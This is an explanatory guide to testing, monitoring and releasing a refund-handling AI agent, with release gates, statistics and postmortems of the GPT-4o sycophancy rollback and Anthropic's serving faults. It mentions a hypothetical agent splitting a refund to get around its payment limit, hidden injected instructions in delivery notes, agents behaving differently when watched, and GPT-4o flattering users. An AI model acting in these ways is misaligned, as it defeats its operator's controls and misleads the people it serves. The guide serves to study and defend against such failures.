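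The 95% interval on that estimate is about plus or minus 1.9 points, compared with 1.6 for a purely random sample of 400. The estimate is slightly less precise, but staff have 44 bad traces to learn from instead of about 12. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where one more bad trace would raise the estimate by almost half a point. If staff had read no unflagged traces, they could not have estimated how many errors the rule missed, even with reweighting.

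The hamel.dev guide advises investigating when the lower end of the interval rises above a threshold. If the shop tolerates wrong refusals in 2% of sessions, an estimate of 2.9% with a range from 1.0% to 4.8% wouldn't yet trigger an investigation. Waiting is reasonable for common and reversible mistakes, but a serious one, such as a payment to a stranger's card, warrants investigation after a single confirmed case.

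The guide suggests reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 unusual ones a week in between. It recommends a full review after any incident or sudden rise in complaints. These samples are meant for discovering kinds of failure and are much too small to measure how often a rare one occurs.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose the shop runs a detector for serious errors on every session. One session in 1,000 has such an error, which makes 20 a day. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 18 of them and misses two. Its specificity is 99%, so it also flags 1% of the 19,980 good sessions, or about 200. Staff receive about 218 alarms a day, of which 18 are real. In general:

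share of alarms that are real = sensitivity × rate / [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

That gives 0.0009 / 0.01089, or 8.3%. An attack filter has the same problem with honest customers, as the previous section described. When errors are this rare, improving specificity helps far more than improving sensitivity.

| Detector | Real errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
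|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| 100% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 18 | 20 | 47% |

It is hard to know which row describes a real detector. A detector that flags 1% of good sessions has a 13% chance of flagging none in a test on 200 good traces, so one that gets a perfect result on that test could still raise 200 false alarms a day.

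The total number of alarms is also a poor guide to whether the agent is getting worse. If serious errors doubled to 40 a day, alarms would rise from about 218 to 236. Chance alone moves the daily total by about 15 in either direction, so the shop would need roughly six days to notice the change reliably. If staff checked every alarm, they would notice on the first day that confirmed errors had risen from about 18 to 36. At three minutes each, 218 checks take about eleven hours. A shop without enough staff time for this could first check the alarms that involve money or personal details, then a random selection of the rest.

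### Telling a changed agent from changed customers

A fall in the resolution rate can come from the model, the tools, the shop's data or the customers. Chauvin and colleagues tracked endpoints and found that providers sometimes change a hosted model without notice. Announced upgrades cause problems too. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests become so closely fitted to one model that a newer one can break the agent, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one.

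People also adapt to an agent. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to document changes in users' behaviour caused by using the system. The shop's customers might learn that "it arrived cracked" gets a faster refund than "I don't like the colour", and word their requests accordingly.

A change in the mix of requests can lower the resolution rate even if the agent handles each kind as well as before. Suppose that 10% of sessions concern gifts, where the customer has no order number, and the agent resolves 50% of these and 83.3% of the others. Its overall rate is 80%. After Christmas, gifts make up 30% of sessions and the overall rate falls to 73%. An engineer who saw only the overall rate might rewrite the prompt, even though it didn't cause the drop.

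To tell these causes apart, the shop can run the same test tasks every day, once with the mock tools and once with read-only live tools, such as the courier's tracking page. Payments in the second run still go to the mock ledger.

| Daily measurement | Model and harness | Tools | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks with mock tools | As they are today | Fixed | Fixed |
| Fixed tasks with live read-only tools | As they are today | As they are today | Fixed |
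| Real sessions | As they are today | As they are today | As they are today |

If results get worse in all three rows, the model or harness has probably changed. If they hold steady with mock tools but get worse in the other two rows, the shop should look at its tools. If only the real sessions get worse, the most likely cause is a change in what customers ask, although the agent may have become worse at something the fixed tasks don't cover. If the fixed tasks fail but real sessions don't, the test may have broken, for instance because a task depends on today's date.

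A small set of tasks is enough to detect a large change. Suppose the shop runs 100 tasks that the agent passes 99% of the time, and raises an alarm when at least four fail on the same day. If failures are independent, a false alarm occurs about once every 54 days. If a provider's update lowers the pass rate to 95%, there is a 74% chance of an alarm on the first day and a 93% chance within two days. Smaller drops take longer to detect, and the shop has to pool several days' results. The tasks must stay the same for the comparison to work, so when staff add a new task, they should report its results separately at first.

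The grader can drift as well. An LLM judge usually runs on a hosted model that its provider may change. To detect such a change, the shop can have its judge regrade the same 200 stored traces every week. Because the traces stay the same, different verdicts mean that the judge has changed. Even an unchanged judge can make different mistakes on a different agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines this problem and recommends auditing comparisons between versions with reference labels, and using judges to decide where to audit.

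### What monitoring cannot see

Some harm happens outside the trace. The agent may promise a refund by Friday, and the trace ends with a successful payment. If the bank takes until Tuesday, the customer may miss a bill, and the shop will have no record of it. Other harm can't be seen in any single trace. If the agent granted slightly fewer refunds to people who write in poor English, a reviewer could read hundreds of reasonable-looking refusals without noticing. To find the pattern, the shop would have to compare refund rates between groups, and it may not know who belongs to which group.

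The shop also doesn't hear from customers who leave without complaining. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 600 customers a day and one in 20 complains. The shop gets 30 complaints. If a new version apologises more warmly and only one in 40 complains, the shop gets 15, but the agent still wrongly refuses 600 customers. Asking more customers for feedback is of limited help. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. The shop would learn more by having staff decide a random sample of refused claims again from scratch, whether or not the customer complained.

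For some sessions, nobody ever learns the right answer. For example, a customer says a parcel never arrived, the courier recorded it as delivered, and the agent has to decide whether to give a refund. Staff who review the trace have the same conflicting evidence as the agent. They can check whether the agent followed the policy and whether such claims become more common on one route or from one group of accounts, but they can't establish whether the customer deserved a refund.

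In other cases, errors are discovered late. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose developers learned about errors only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. If a cardholder disputes a payment six weeks after the session, the shop should count the error against the version that handled the session. Otherwise, the old version's errors will be counted against the new one, whose own errors won't show up until later.

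An agent might also behave differently because it recognises that someone is watching. Rao and colleagues list detecting deceptive behaviour as an unsolved problem in monitoring. A refund agent has little obvious reason to deceive the shop, but its account of what it did can still be wrong. Staff should therefore compare the trace with the payment system's records, which the agent can't write to.

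### Reading private conversations

The details that make traces useful also make them sensitive, because they include names, addresses, purchases and sometimes photographs of people's homes. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Some teams had contracts that stop the model's provider from training on this data, but those contracts don't determine which employees at their own company may read a conversation.

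The hamel.dev guide argues that nothing replaces looking at real interactions, and it ranks the options when privacy limits access to them. The best is to find real data that the team may inspect, for example from customers who agree to share it. The second is to work with people who already have access, such as the shop's support staff. The third is to remove personal details from the traces, and the last resort is to invent conversations.

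Each option makes measurement less reliable. Customers who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse, so the agent's error rate in the shared conversations may not apply to all customers. Automatic redaction misses some personal details and can remove information that a reviewer needs. If it deletes all dates, reviewers cannot check whether the agent counted the 30 days correctly. The shop could instead shift every date in a session by the same number of days, which hides when the purchase happened but preserves the interval.

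Removing names doesn't always keep users anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user. Some monitoring tools report only overall patterns, not individual conversations. This protects customers better, but an employee who learns from such a report that 3% of refusals look wrong can't use it to find the people who are owed money. A sensible compromise for the shop is to let code check every session, restrict full traces to a few trained reviewers, log who opens them, and delete them once the period for disputing payments ends.

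### How many teams do this

Surveys suggest that far more teams record what their agents do than check whether it was right. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (2026) reports 1,340 responses collected in November and December 2025. In the table, "observability" has its usual meaning of tools that show what a running system is doing.

| Practice | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
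|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Traces of individual steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline evaluation | 52.4% | Not reported |
| Evaluation of live traffic | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

LangChain sells tools for tracing and evaluation, and its audience probably uses such tools more than most. Almost half of the respondents to its survey worked at companies with fewer than 100 people, and larger companies may record less. Dynatrace, which also sells observability software, surveyed 919 senior leaders at large enterprises for *The Pulse of Agentic AI 2026* (2026). Nearly 70% of the organisations surveyed used observability while introducing agents, according to APMdigest's *Enterprises Are Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point*, though senior leaders may know less than their engineers about what the company logs.

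*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports a third survey, which asked what teams monitor. Barr Yaron of the investment firm Amplify ran it with the software companies Notion and Vercel and received 1,048 responses. Of those who answered the question, 56% monitored quality or task success, 48% cost and 37% user feedback. Only 16% monitored failed tool calls and 15% safety or policy violations. The question covered all AI features, including some that call no tools, which may partly explain the low figure for tool calls. But among teams that used agents, the share whose agents could write data rose from 52% to 89% in a year, so many have reason to watch tool calls closely.

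Pan and colleagues, mostly academics, surveyed people who had agents in production or pilot use between July and October 2025. Of the 31 who answered the question about methods, 74% relied on human checks, 52% on LLM judges and 42% on rules. With so few answers, each percentage could be off by more than 15 points. In their separate case studies, 15 of the 20 teams had no prepared set of tasks with expected answers. The 25% that did is lower than LangChain's 52.4% for offline evaluation, but the studies define testing differently and neither sample is random.

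### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires post-market monitoring of high-risk AI systems. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and use it to check that the system still complies with the Act. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that decides who gets a loan would.

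NIST's publications in the United States are non-binding guidance. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and wider effects on society. They drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that experts still lack agreed standards for what to measure or what to do when something looks wrong. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's logic, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure.

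More specific advice followed in October, after a series of incidents with advanced agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, keeping evidence, and giving outsiders a way to report problems. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

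The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, such as unauthorised financial transactions. If the refund agent split a $400 refund into four payments to get around its $100 limit, that could qualify. If it did so because of hidden text in the delivery instructions, it would not count as a control incident under the guidance, because an attacker instructed the action. The shop should record both kinds of event, along with near-misses such as a $400 payment that the payment system rejected. Standards are still developing, and NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

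## How are the methods combined into one release process?

The refund shop wants to move its agent to a cheaper model and cut the prompt from 3,000 words to 1,200, which would save 10 cents a session, or $2,000 a day. (All figures for the shop in this section are illustrative.) A release process runs the cheap, harmless tests on such a change first and the live tests last. Release gates separate the steps. These are conditions that a new version must meet before it reaches more users.

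### Setting limits from the harm

The shop first writes down what the change is for and what it must not damage. Microsoft's guide for its agent platform, *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry* (2026), pairs each target with mandatory requirements. If the target is lower cost, the new version must still meet a minimum quality, stay within an agreed margin, pass every critical check and respond fast enough, no matter how much it saves.

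The limits themselves can come from what each failure costs:

largest acceptable rate = loss accepted per day / (loss per failure × sessions per day)

A session that the agent fails to resolve costs about $5 in staff time. If the resolution rate fell by 2 points, 400 more sessions a day would go to staff and the whole saving would be gone. The shop sets its final limit at a fall of 1 point, which keeps at least half of the saving. An overpayment costs $25 on average and the shop will accept losses of $500 a day, so the limit is 20 overpayments a day, or 0.1% of sessions. Nobody can undo a payment to a stranger's card or the disclosure of an address, so one confirmed case of either stops the release at any step.

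Wrong refusals are harder to monitor. Suppose the shop would accept 100 more of them a day, a rise from 2% to 2.5% of sessions. To detect a rise of that size in live traffic, staff would have to recheck the decisions in about 13,800 sessions from each version. The shop therefore looks for wrong refusals mainly in offline tests.

Strict limits can also block harmless versions. Suppose such a version passes any single regression run 99.9% of the time. A gate that requires a perfect record on 300 tasks, with five runs each, would stop it 78% of the time. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* warns that loose thresholds let bad versions through while tight ones block legitimate work, and advises starting at the agent's current level and tightening later. The hamel.dev guide suggests separate pass rates for failures that should block a release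 and failures the team can tolerate. If the shop requires perfection on only 30 critical tasks, the chance of a false stop falls to 14%, and each false stop takes someone an hour of reading traces.

Limits set relative to the previous version can also let quality decline gradually. Microsoft's *Implement progressive deployment strategies* gives the example of a canary that fails if it misses 15% more software vulnerabilities than the version in production. Five consecutive releases just within this limit would roughly double the number of missed vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Build regression testing pipelines to detect agent drift* recommends comparing every new version with a fixed baseline, which would expose such a decline.

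### One change, from proposal to full release

| Step | Evidence required | Who can stop it | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | 300 tasks, five runs each | Test engineer | Any failure on the 30 critical tasks, or under 98% on the rest |
| Harder offline tasks | 500 tasks, nine paired runs | Test engineer | The 95% interval includes a loss of 2 points |
| Adversarial tests | Saved attacks and 4,000 new attempts | Head of fraud | A new, repeatable way to get money against the policy |
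| Replay | 20,000 recorded openings | Head of support | More than 12 overpayments |
| Shadow run | Two days of live requests | Engineer on call | Slow replies, a smaller saving, or a payment request that escapes the harness |
| Canary at 1% | One day, with staff reading all 200 sessions | Any member of support staff | One serious error, or a collapse in resolution |
| Canary at 5% | Seven days | Head of support | The 95% interval includes a loss of 2 points |
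| Canary at 25% | Seven days | Head of support | The 95% interval includes a loss of 1 point |
| Full release | Continuous monitoring | Engineer on call | One serious error, or under 78% resolved on any day |

The replay limit is 12 overpayments rather than 20 because a version with 13 in the sample could plausibly exceed 20 a day in use.

In Microsoft's October 2026 post *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, a person approves every release. In a training guide from Anthropic, the team that owns the change approves it once the automated tests have passed. That suits a change to a coding agent's instructions because the team can easily reverse it. At the shop, support and fraud staff should have a veto because they would deal with the damage while the engineers got credit for the saving. Anyone listed in the table can stop the release immediately, but restarting it requires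 a written reason.

The agent's version must also stay the same throughout the release process. By default, Foundry sends users to the latest version of an agent, so creating a candidate can put it in front of customers. Microsoft advises teams to lock the version that users reach before creating the candidate, then record the candidate's exact version and promote only that one. A company with several regions has to verify each one separately. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production*, a practitioner's guide, recommends also locking the versions of the tasks, the judge's model and prompt, and the grading code, because a change in any of them makes the comparison harder to interpret.

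The first release attempt fails the offline regression suite. Someone had cut the sentence that says the day of delivery counts as day 0, and the agent now refuses the cracked kettle on day 30 in four runs out of five. Anthropic's guide describes a similar hypothetical case at an insurer. An engineer shortens a coding agent's instructions and drops a line against logging full responses, which looks redundant because two other safeguards keep labelled personal data out of the logs. The agent then logs an unlabelled field containing a customer's name and phone number. Of the five checks, only the one that looks for logged responses fails.

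The shop's engineer restores the sentence and runs the 500 harder tasks with all four combinations of model and prompt. Testing four versions on live customers would take too long, but testing them offline requires only 18,000 trials.

| | Full prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 77% |
| New model | 82% | 81% |

The new combination scores 1 point more than the current one, with an interval from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 2.4, so it passes. The short prompt seems to hurt the old model more than the new one, though nine runs are barely enough to establish a difference of that size. The engineer also has a fallback in the table, the new model with the full prompt.

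**Attacks.** A repeatable trick worth $100 would cancel the saving if fraudsters used it 20 times a day, so the head of fraud can block the release if testers find even one. A tester finds that when a customer insists a parcel held two kettles, the agent refunds $80 on a $40 order. The current version makes the same mistake, so blocking the new one would not prevent the fraud. The shop instead changes the payment system to reject any refund above the order's value, which fixes the problem in both versions, and the release continues.

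**Replay and shadow run.** The new version overpays in 7 of 20,000 replayed sessions. Staff also read 200 sessions in which the two versions acted differently, and notice that the new one asks for a photograph in 9% of sessions, up from 4%. The policy allows this, but customers may not put up with it, so the head of support decides to measure during the canary how many people leave after such a request. The shadow run confirms the saving and shows that replies are fast enough when the courier's live service is busy.

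**Canary.** After seven days at 5%, the new version has resolved 77.5% of its sessions and the control group 80%. The loss is 2.5 points (interval 1.1 to 3.9), so the shop rolls back. Most of the lost sessions ended just after the agent asked for a photograph. The engineer limits these requests to orders above $50, which creates a new version that has to start again at the regression suite. This version gains 0.3 points at the 5% stage and 0.4 at the 25% stage (interval −0.2 to 1.0), and the shop releases it to everyone.

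All of this took 37 days and cost up to $74,000 in delayed savings. The version that failed the canary would have sent 500 more sessions a day to staff, at a daily cost of $2,500, for a net loss of only $500 a day after the saving. Fewer gates would have saved the shop money on this release. But the gates are insurance against rarer, more expensive faults, and the shop can reasonably use shorter stages for changes that are unlikely to affect payments or personal details.

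### When the evidence conflicts

The offline tasks predicted a gain of 1 point, but the canary measured a loss of 2.5. Simulated customers send a photograph whenever the agent asks for one, which real customers don't always do. The canary result should take precedence over the offline score in judging how customers fare, provided that someone has checked the random assignment and ruled out a fault that affected only one group. The two results should not be averaged.

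Some apparent conflicts are only noise. After two days at 5%, the interval on the difference is about plus or minus 2.5 points. A measured loss of 1 point is therefore consistent with a real gain of 1 point, so the shop should keep collecting data unless a serious error appears.

Suppose the opposite conflict occurs: the canary raised the resolution rate by 3 percentage points, but the replay had found too many overpayments. This conflict is more tempting to ignore. However, the overpayments may have caused the higher resolution rate, since overpaid customers rarely complain, so the improvement can't justify a breach of the payment limit.

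Sometimes the test is wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the task as written but got the customer a better result. When the shop finds a trace like that, someone who didn't build the new version should read it. If the test is at fault, the shop should repair it and rerun both versions rather than waive the gate. Loopholes that please customers can also cost the shop money, so the head of support decides whether the policy permits them.

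Experienced support staff may distrust a new version even when all its metrics are good. They may have noticed something that nobody measures, or just prefer what they are used to. The shop can give them two days to find traces that illustrate the problem. If they can't, they compare 40 pairs of replies to the same requests without knowing which version wrote which. If the versions were equally good, staff would prefer the old version's reply in about 20 pairs, and the chance of their preferring it in 27 or more would be only 2%. If they do prefer it that often, the shop should send the new version back, even if no metric explains the preference. Otherwise, the release can move to the next stage while staff watch for the problem. If the worry is about something irreversible, such as the agent being too trusting about identity, the shop should hold the release until red-teamers have tested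 for it.

The shop has to write these rules before it sees any results. Otherwise, the people who want the saving will find reasons to believe whichever number is better.

### From a live failure to a new test

Two weeks after the release, a customer complains about a refusal. The courier has changed its date format, and the agent read 4 May as 5 April. Staff first pay the customer and look for others with the same problem. Then they save the trace and work out the cause.

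Microsoft advises teams to rule out a failing tool, changed requests and a changed grader before rewriting an agent's instructions. Here, the best fix is a few lines of code that convert the courier's dates, rather than a new sentence in the prompt. Before the repair, the engineer confirms that the agent fails the new test, which uses a mock courier with the new date format.

*Evaluating AI Agents in Production* recommends keeping a trace, a label, a task and a grader for every diagnosed failure. The label has to be specific enough to test, such as "date misread" rather than "tool problem". The test must also run the current agent, because rechecking the old trace would show only that the old failure happened. In Anthropic's guide, the team responsible for an incident writes the test, and the company tracks how long that takes. It also compares how many regressions the tests catch with how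 many appear in production.

Vendors have begun to automate this loop. In Microsoft's design, a schedule or an alert starts the process, software samples recent traces, and people review the labels. An optimizer then searches for better instructions, tool descriptions or models. An engineer reviews its proposal, and the new version must pass a regression suite that the optimizer never used. The customer's own team still supplies the mock tools, the release rules and the canary routing. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that the optimizer is still in preview. The hamel.dev guide recommends caution with such tools in general because they can improve an agent's results on known failures but can't discover new ones.

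#### How a suite of past failures goes wrong

A test suite that grows only from failures gets easier over time. Suppose the shop starts with 500 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, then adds 20 tasks a month from repaired failures, and the agent passes 99% of these. After a year, the score on all 740 tasks is 86%, although the agent has not improved on the original tasks.

The suite also fills up with wrong refusals, because they produce most of the complaints, so it no longer resembles what customers ask. Near-duplicate tasks make this worse. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* warns that an agent can pass many copies of a test for a bug found in March while the suite misses a new form of that bug in June. It recommends grouping similar failures and keeping one task from each group, then broadening that task if the failure returns.

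Removing duplicates improves a regression suite but doesn't make it representative. Microsoft's sampling tool, for example, filters out repetitive messages to get more varied conversations. If 30% of customers ask where their refund is, their conversations may supply only a handful of tasks, and the pass rate no longer shows how the agent performs on a typical day. The shop therefore also needs a fresh random sample, perhaps 200 sessions a month that staff label from scratch.

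The shop also needs tasks that its engineers never see. Suppose they try ten equally good prompts and keep the one with the best score. If each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner will on average score 2.3 points above its true level. Testing the winner once on a held-back set of tasks removes this bias, but the shop has to replace those tasks regularly, as it does with private attacks. The agent shouldn't see the tests either. In Anthropic's guide, the tests are deleted from a coding agent's workspace before each run.

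Old tests can also waste money. The hamel.dev guide suggests running a test less often, or retiring it, once every version passes it. The guide makes an exception for expensive failures, such as disclosing confidential information, which a team should still test for before each release.

### Do several imperfect checks add up to a good one?

The usual argument for combining methods comes from the "Swiss cheese" model, which the psychologist James Reason developed to explain accidents. Each layer of protection has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Anthropic applies the model to agents and argues that one method will catch failures that another misses.

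If three checks each miss 20% of faults independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of faults get past all three. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which independent layers reduce the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion. But if all three checks miss the same faults, 20% get through, and the second and third checks add nothing. Checks that cover each other's weaknesses can let through less than 0.8%, and no faults would get through if none escaped more than one check.

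Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose a share s of faults is invisible to all three checks, and the checks miss the remaining faults independently. Each check still misses 20% overall, so it misses a share q of the remaining faults:

q = (0.2 − s) / (1 − s)

share that gets through = s + (1 − s) × q<sup>3</sup>

| Faults invisible to all three checks | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
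| 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% |

As more checks are added, even a small shared blind spot soon accounts for nearly all the faults that escape. If three checks all miss the same 5% of faults, a fourth of the same kind would reduce the proportion that escapes only from 5.4% to 5.1%. A much weaker check that caught half of all faults, including half of those in the blind spot, would reduce it to 2.7%.

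The shop could create such blind spots by using the same judge, metric or test build for several methods. For example, if one LLM judge scores the offline tests, replay, canary and monitoring, and it accepts any refusal that sounds polite, all four will miss polite refusals that are wrong. If several methods measure only resolution, an overpaid customer will count as resolved in all of them. The regression suite, red team and replay all use the mock payment system, so if it rejects duplicate payments and the live one doesn't, none of them can find an agent that pays twice.

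Using different models may not be enough to make checks independent. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write the same program separately, and found that the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a repeat of this experiment, in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used 48 programs from five coding agents and 23 models and also found substantial shared failure. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. The size of the effect may differ for a task like grading a refund, which is unlike writing a program.

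Practitioners disagree about whether the judge should come from a different model family than the agent. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* recommends that it should, and describes PoLL, a panel of small judges from several families. The panel matched human verdicts better than a single GPT-4 judge at less than a seventh of the cost, though GPT-4 is now very old. The hamel.dev guide says it is usually fine to use the agent's own model, because judging one narrow question is a different task and the judge's agreement with people is what matters. Measuring that agreement is a good test of a single judge, but it doesn't show whether the judge's few errors fall on the same sessions that the other checks miss.

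The shop can measure that overlap by planting faults. Suppose it builds 100 faulty runs and the first check misses 20. If a second check is independent and misses 20% of faults, it should miss about four of those 20. It would miss ten or more by chance only 0.3% of the time, so if it does, the two checks probably tend to miss the same faults. But people choose which faults to plant, so the test won't cover kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

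Some of the most independent layers are controls outside the model rather than tests, such as the payment system's rule against refunds above the order's value. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent and overlapping layers for general-purpose AI, including such controls, but says this approach is unlikely to be enough on its own.

### What teams do, and what a small team can do

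Few of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 used anything close to the full process. Of the five that had their own test tasks, one wrote them from scratch with experts, and four drew on existing data such as logs and support tickets. Another team used no automated evaluation and adjusted its agent by hand for each client. In the survey, 39% of developers with deployed agents had compared them with the software or people the agents might replace, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed.

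Instead, these teams mostly limited what their agents could do. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about half mainly served the company's own employees. Interviewed teams often released an agent to colleagues first, because mistakes there do less harm and experts are nearby. Some gave their agents read-only access, and others checked every change in a sandbox before it reached live systems. Agents have become more capable and more widely used since the survey, so the percentages have probably changed.

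Such limits are especially useful to a company without much traffic. For example, if a smaller shop with 200 refund sessions a day gives half of them to a new version, its canary can detect a fall from 80% to 70% in about three days. Detecting a fall to 78% would take 65 days, so the canary is practical only for catching large drops.

| Step | 20,000 sessions a day | 200 sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
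| Offline tests | 800 tasks, repeated runs | 30 tasks from real complaints, five runs each |
| Adversarial tests | Saved attacks and 4,000 new attempts | Saved attacks, and two colleagues trying to cheat the agent for an afternoon |
| Replay | 20,000 openings | 50 openings, read by one expert |
| Live test | 1%, 5% and 25% of traffic | Staff approve every payment for a week |
| Monitoring | Graders and samples | One person reads every session at first |

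The smaller shop's one advantage is that a person who spends a minute on each session can read the whole day's traffic in just over three hours. The hamel.dev guide sets a lower minimum, in which one expert who knows the customers spends 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change and has the final say on quality. This will catch common faults but not rare ones, so the smaller shop should keep staff approval for large refunds even after the trial week.

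More automation doesn't always help a shop this small. AWS's *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes* includes gates that automatically block a release and alarms that trigger a rollback in the fourth of its five maturity levels. The smaller shop's resolution rate would fall below 74% by chance about once every ten weeks, so an automatic rollback at that threshold would regularly withdraw good versions. The shop could still automate its response to events that can be detected without statistics, such as a refund larger than the order.

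Even 30 evaluation tasks can save a small team a lot of time when a new model comes out. Anthropic says that teams without evaluations face weeks of testing, while teams with them can upgrade in days. Anthropic sells models and benefits when customers upgrade quickly, but a team that has already written down what a correct refund looks like has less to work out with each new model.

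## Why have bad releases passed every check?

OpenAI and Anthropic have far more staff, tests and traffic than the refund shop, yet both have released versions that passed their checks and then had to withdraw them. Both published accounts of what each check had shown. A fault can get through for several reasons:

- **Missing test.** Nobody wrote a test for the fault.
- **Weak measurement.** A relevant test was too small or too noisy to show it.
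- **Wrong metric.** The team measured something that stayed good, or even improved, as the product got worse.
- **Overruled warning.** Somebody raised a concern and the company released the version anyway.

Only a weak measurement can be cured by collecting more of the same data. (Figures in this section that follow the word "suppose" are illustrative.)

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which was then a chatbot rather than a full agent. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

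OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks on the update. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and people seemed to like the update. Experts talk to each new OpenAI model at length before release, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. No release test measured flattery, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.

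The warning sounds more specific in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the report, engineers A/B-tested a handful of candidates. Users preferred the replies from one, known as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, the favourable user data decided the matter.

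The update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating as a measure of success, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked HH.

A grader that checked for flattery could have found it in those same conversations, or with fewer resources in an offline test. OpenAI hasn't published a flattery rate for HH. Suppose the update doubled the share of flattering replies from 15% to 30%. By the earlier formula for canary releases, about 120 replies from each version would be enough to detect the change. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* reported that developer Tim Duffy had built another by the time of the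 rollback.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers overruling the experts the biggest mistake. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic, pointing out that a release like this involves hundreds of measurements and that researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feelings. Lambert adds that models often seem odd and that it is hard to say what is wrong with them.

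Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers object to versions that turn out fine. Suppose one version in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad versions and 30% of the good ones. Then only 23% of the versions they object to would be bad. That is too low to justify canceling a release at every objection, but it is more than double the 10% risk for any version, so it would be well worth taking a few days to turn "it feels off" into a test.

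By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was among those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". If that version was also the control in the A/B test, which seems likely, the test compared HH with a model that already flattered people. Comparing HH with an older, fixed baseline would have given OpenAI a better chance of noticing the trend.

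### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

A few months later, three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the dates.

| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | Worse answers to some requests |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
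| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | 4 and 12 September | The likeliest next token sometimes disappeared from the model's options |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because once one request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too.

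Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released the changes to small canary groups first. It says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that an evaluation may miss the damage because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its public incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes, 38 days after the first fault began.

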